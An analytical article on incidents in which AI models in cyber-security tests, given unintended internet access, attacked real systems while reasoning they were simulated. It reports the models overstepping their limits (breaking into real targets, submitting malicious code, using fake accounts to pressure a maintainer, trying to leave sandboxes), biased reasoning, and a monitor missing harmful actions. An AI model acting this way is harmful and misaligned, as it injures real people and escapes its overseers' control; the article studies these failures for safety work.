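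The last two tests could hardly distinguish the hypotheses. Someone may have removed the storage location after the model's training data ended. The reply took 0.155 seconds, in which time a signal in optical fibre travels about 31,000 kilometres. Ignoring processing time, the server could have been almost 4,000 kilometres away even if the request needed four round trips, and a nearby server would answer faster.

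A live secure connection would have been much stronger evidence. The fingerprint alone proves little, because certificates are public and anyone building a replica can copy them. But to complete a secure connection, the server must also prove that it holds the secret key for its certificate, and the certificate needs a valid signature from a trusted authority. Someone building a replica normally has neither the website's key nor the authority's. They could add their own authority to the machine's list of trusted ones, so the model should first check that list, then connect to several well-known sites. If the list contains only genuine authorities and the connections succeed, the model is almost certainly reaching the real sites, perhaps through a relay.

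The internal model had much of this evidence, including genuine certificates from several providers. In its reasoning, it explained the certificates away by supposing that someone was intercepting the connection. When the researchers later asked whether it had been biased, it conceded in one answer that it had no evidence of interception.

This test doesn't prove that an upload would reach the real registry, because a relay could fetch real pages but intercept anything the model tries to publish. The model could find out by trying an upload, but that is the action in question. The test also doesn't show who owns a machine on the internet, so for the neighbouring systems the model needed a list of permitted targets or an answer from the operator.

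Better tests might not have been enough to correct the model's mistake. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, while the original reasoning treated 31% that way. When the researchers replayed the period, the model again concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked those targets, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated.

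The researchers got a larger effect by adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With this instruction, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. Once it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within the next ten turns in only 40% of replays.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

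In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup rather than the models' behavior. The company wrote that the false prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. It criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone, but was encouraged that the internal model, the most recent of the three, had stopped on its own.

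In September, Anthropic still named the configuration error as the immediate cause but also identified two failures in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

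The September experiments also weakened the encouraging sign. When the researchers restarted the internal model from the point where it had recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, half of these runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

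*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for a letter to Congress that attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals, a position Anthropic later withdrew. Anthropic did say in September that it had found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, but a model can be biased and reckless while pursuing only its assigned task.

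### Did the prompt justify the conclusion?

A defender of the July reading could argue that the models had good reason to expect a simulation, because the operator had told them to expect one. The July report also notes that such exercises often contain realistic details, so realism alone doesn't prove that a target is real.

Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet. The model then receives ten independent outputs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. They multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives about 10 to 1 for the real internet, a probability of 91%. If the prompt had instead set the odds at 10,000 to 1 for a simulation, 20 such outputs would raise the probability of the real internet to about 99%. By comparison, Mythos 5 performed more than 1,800 actions after reaching the internet.

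The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. If someone has built a complete replica of the internet, all the outputs will look real together, and a model can't use further realistic outputs to tell the replica from the real internet. This is the total-variation limit from the malware section. The result therefore depends on what share of simulations are complete replicas.

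| Share of simulations that are complete replicas | Probability of the real internet after ten outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |

The defence therefore requires complete replicas to be fairly common. But a replica good enough to explain what Mythos 5 saw would have needed convincing email services, payment pages and security companies that scan new software, most of which had nothing to do with the exercise. Building all this for one test would be extremely expensive, so a model should assign a lower probability to being in such a replica. Mythos 5's reasoning instead treated each new sign that the internet was real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

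A strong prior could excuse a false belief, but not the results of the replays. When extra evidence led the model to reason that the target might be real, that evidence had largely overcome the prior, yet the model continued about as often as before.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access switched on deliberately rather than by accident. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI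 had not told the models to avoid the internet. In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

AISI then ran experiments in simulated copies of the test. The researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The edit did not reduce the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In its mistaken justifications, the model also never implied that simulated targets were real. Random misreadings would produce errors in both directions, so errors in only one direction are a sign of bias.

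*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

### Newer models and the limits of the evidence

Anthropic tested newer models in simulated scenarios based on the incidents. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution within its permitted scope. The second required the model to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The third imitated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

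| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the first two scenarios. But Anthropic's figures don't match its statement that Mythos 5 performed worse than every other production model in all the replications. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, tried to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs, and no production model carried out the Hugging Face attack. Opus 5 also did worse than the original model in one replay of the internal model's incident.

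A larger difficulty is that these scenarios really were simulations, so they can't directly measure how often a model mistakes the real internet for one. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario, it correctly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. The models may also have behaved well because they recognized a test. Anthropic's replays of the AISI case showed a similar contrast between models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models in 0–13%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the difference, while AISI can't rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognized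 the evaluation.

There is some evidence for the training explanation, though Anthropic found no single root cause. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain. Mythos 5's final training also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic feared that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable, but it now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

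The September assessment has other limitations. Its detailed experiments cover three incidents, and language models graded most of the results. Small changes in a question's wording changed the answers. Replays start from text in which the tested model, or another one, has already begun to misbehave, which may encourage the tested model to continue. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as replays with and without a reminder, and less confident in any single percentage.

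An outside investigation could test these conclusions. Anthropic engaged METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts and employees (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). METR had apparently not published its findings by early November. Two other METR publications cover different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August risk report, and the report of 5 November is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

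### Acting safely under either hypothesis

An agent often doesn't need to know whether its environment is real, because it can choose an action that is acceptable either way. If Mythos 5 had stopped and reported that it could find no permitted solution, it would have prevented a break-in on the real internet, and in a simulation it would only have left one exercise unfinished.

The model's own estimate was enough to justify this. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, attacking is worthwhile only if the flag is worth more than 1/19 of the harm a real attack would do. At 1%, the flag must be worth more than 1/99 of that harm. The flag in an exercise has little value beyond the test result, so lowering the estimate from 5% to 1% should not have changed the decision.

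This rule also protects against deliberate deception. In these incidents the claim that there was no internet access was an honest mistake, but a criminal could tell a model the same thing to make it attack a real company. Instead of treating "this is only a simulation" as permission, a model should check whether someone with authority over the target has approved the action, through a channel the requester can't forge.

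Too much caution is also a problem, because testers would learn little about what a model can do if it stopped at every realistic detail. Operators can reduce unnecessary stops by listing the permitted systems and repeating the list during long runs, since the effect of a single reminder faded within a few turns. They should also provide a working way to end the task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, and its behaviour might have been harmless if the command had worked.

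None of these measures makes it safe to leave the internet connection open. Models sometimes ignored reminders they had just received, and the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed nearly all of its harmful actions. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.
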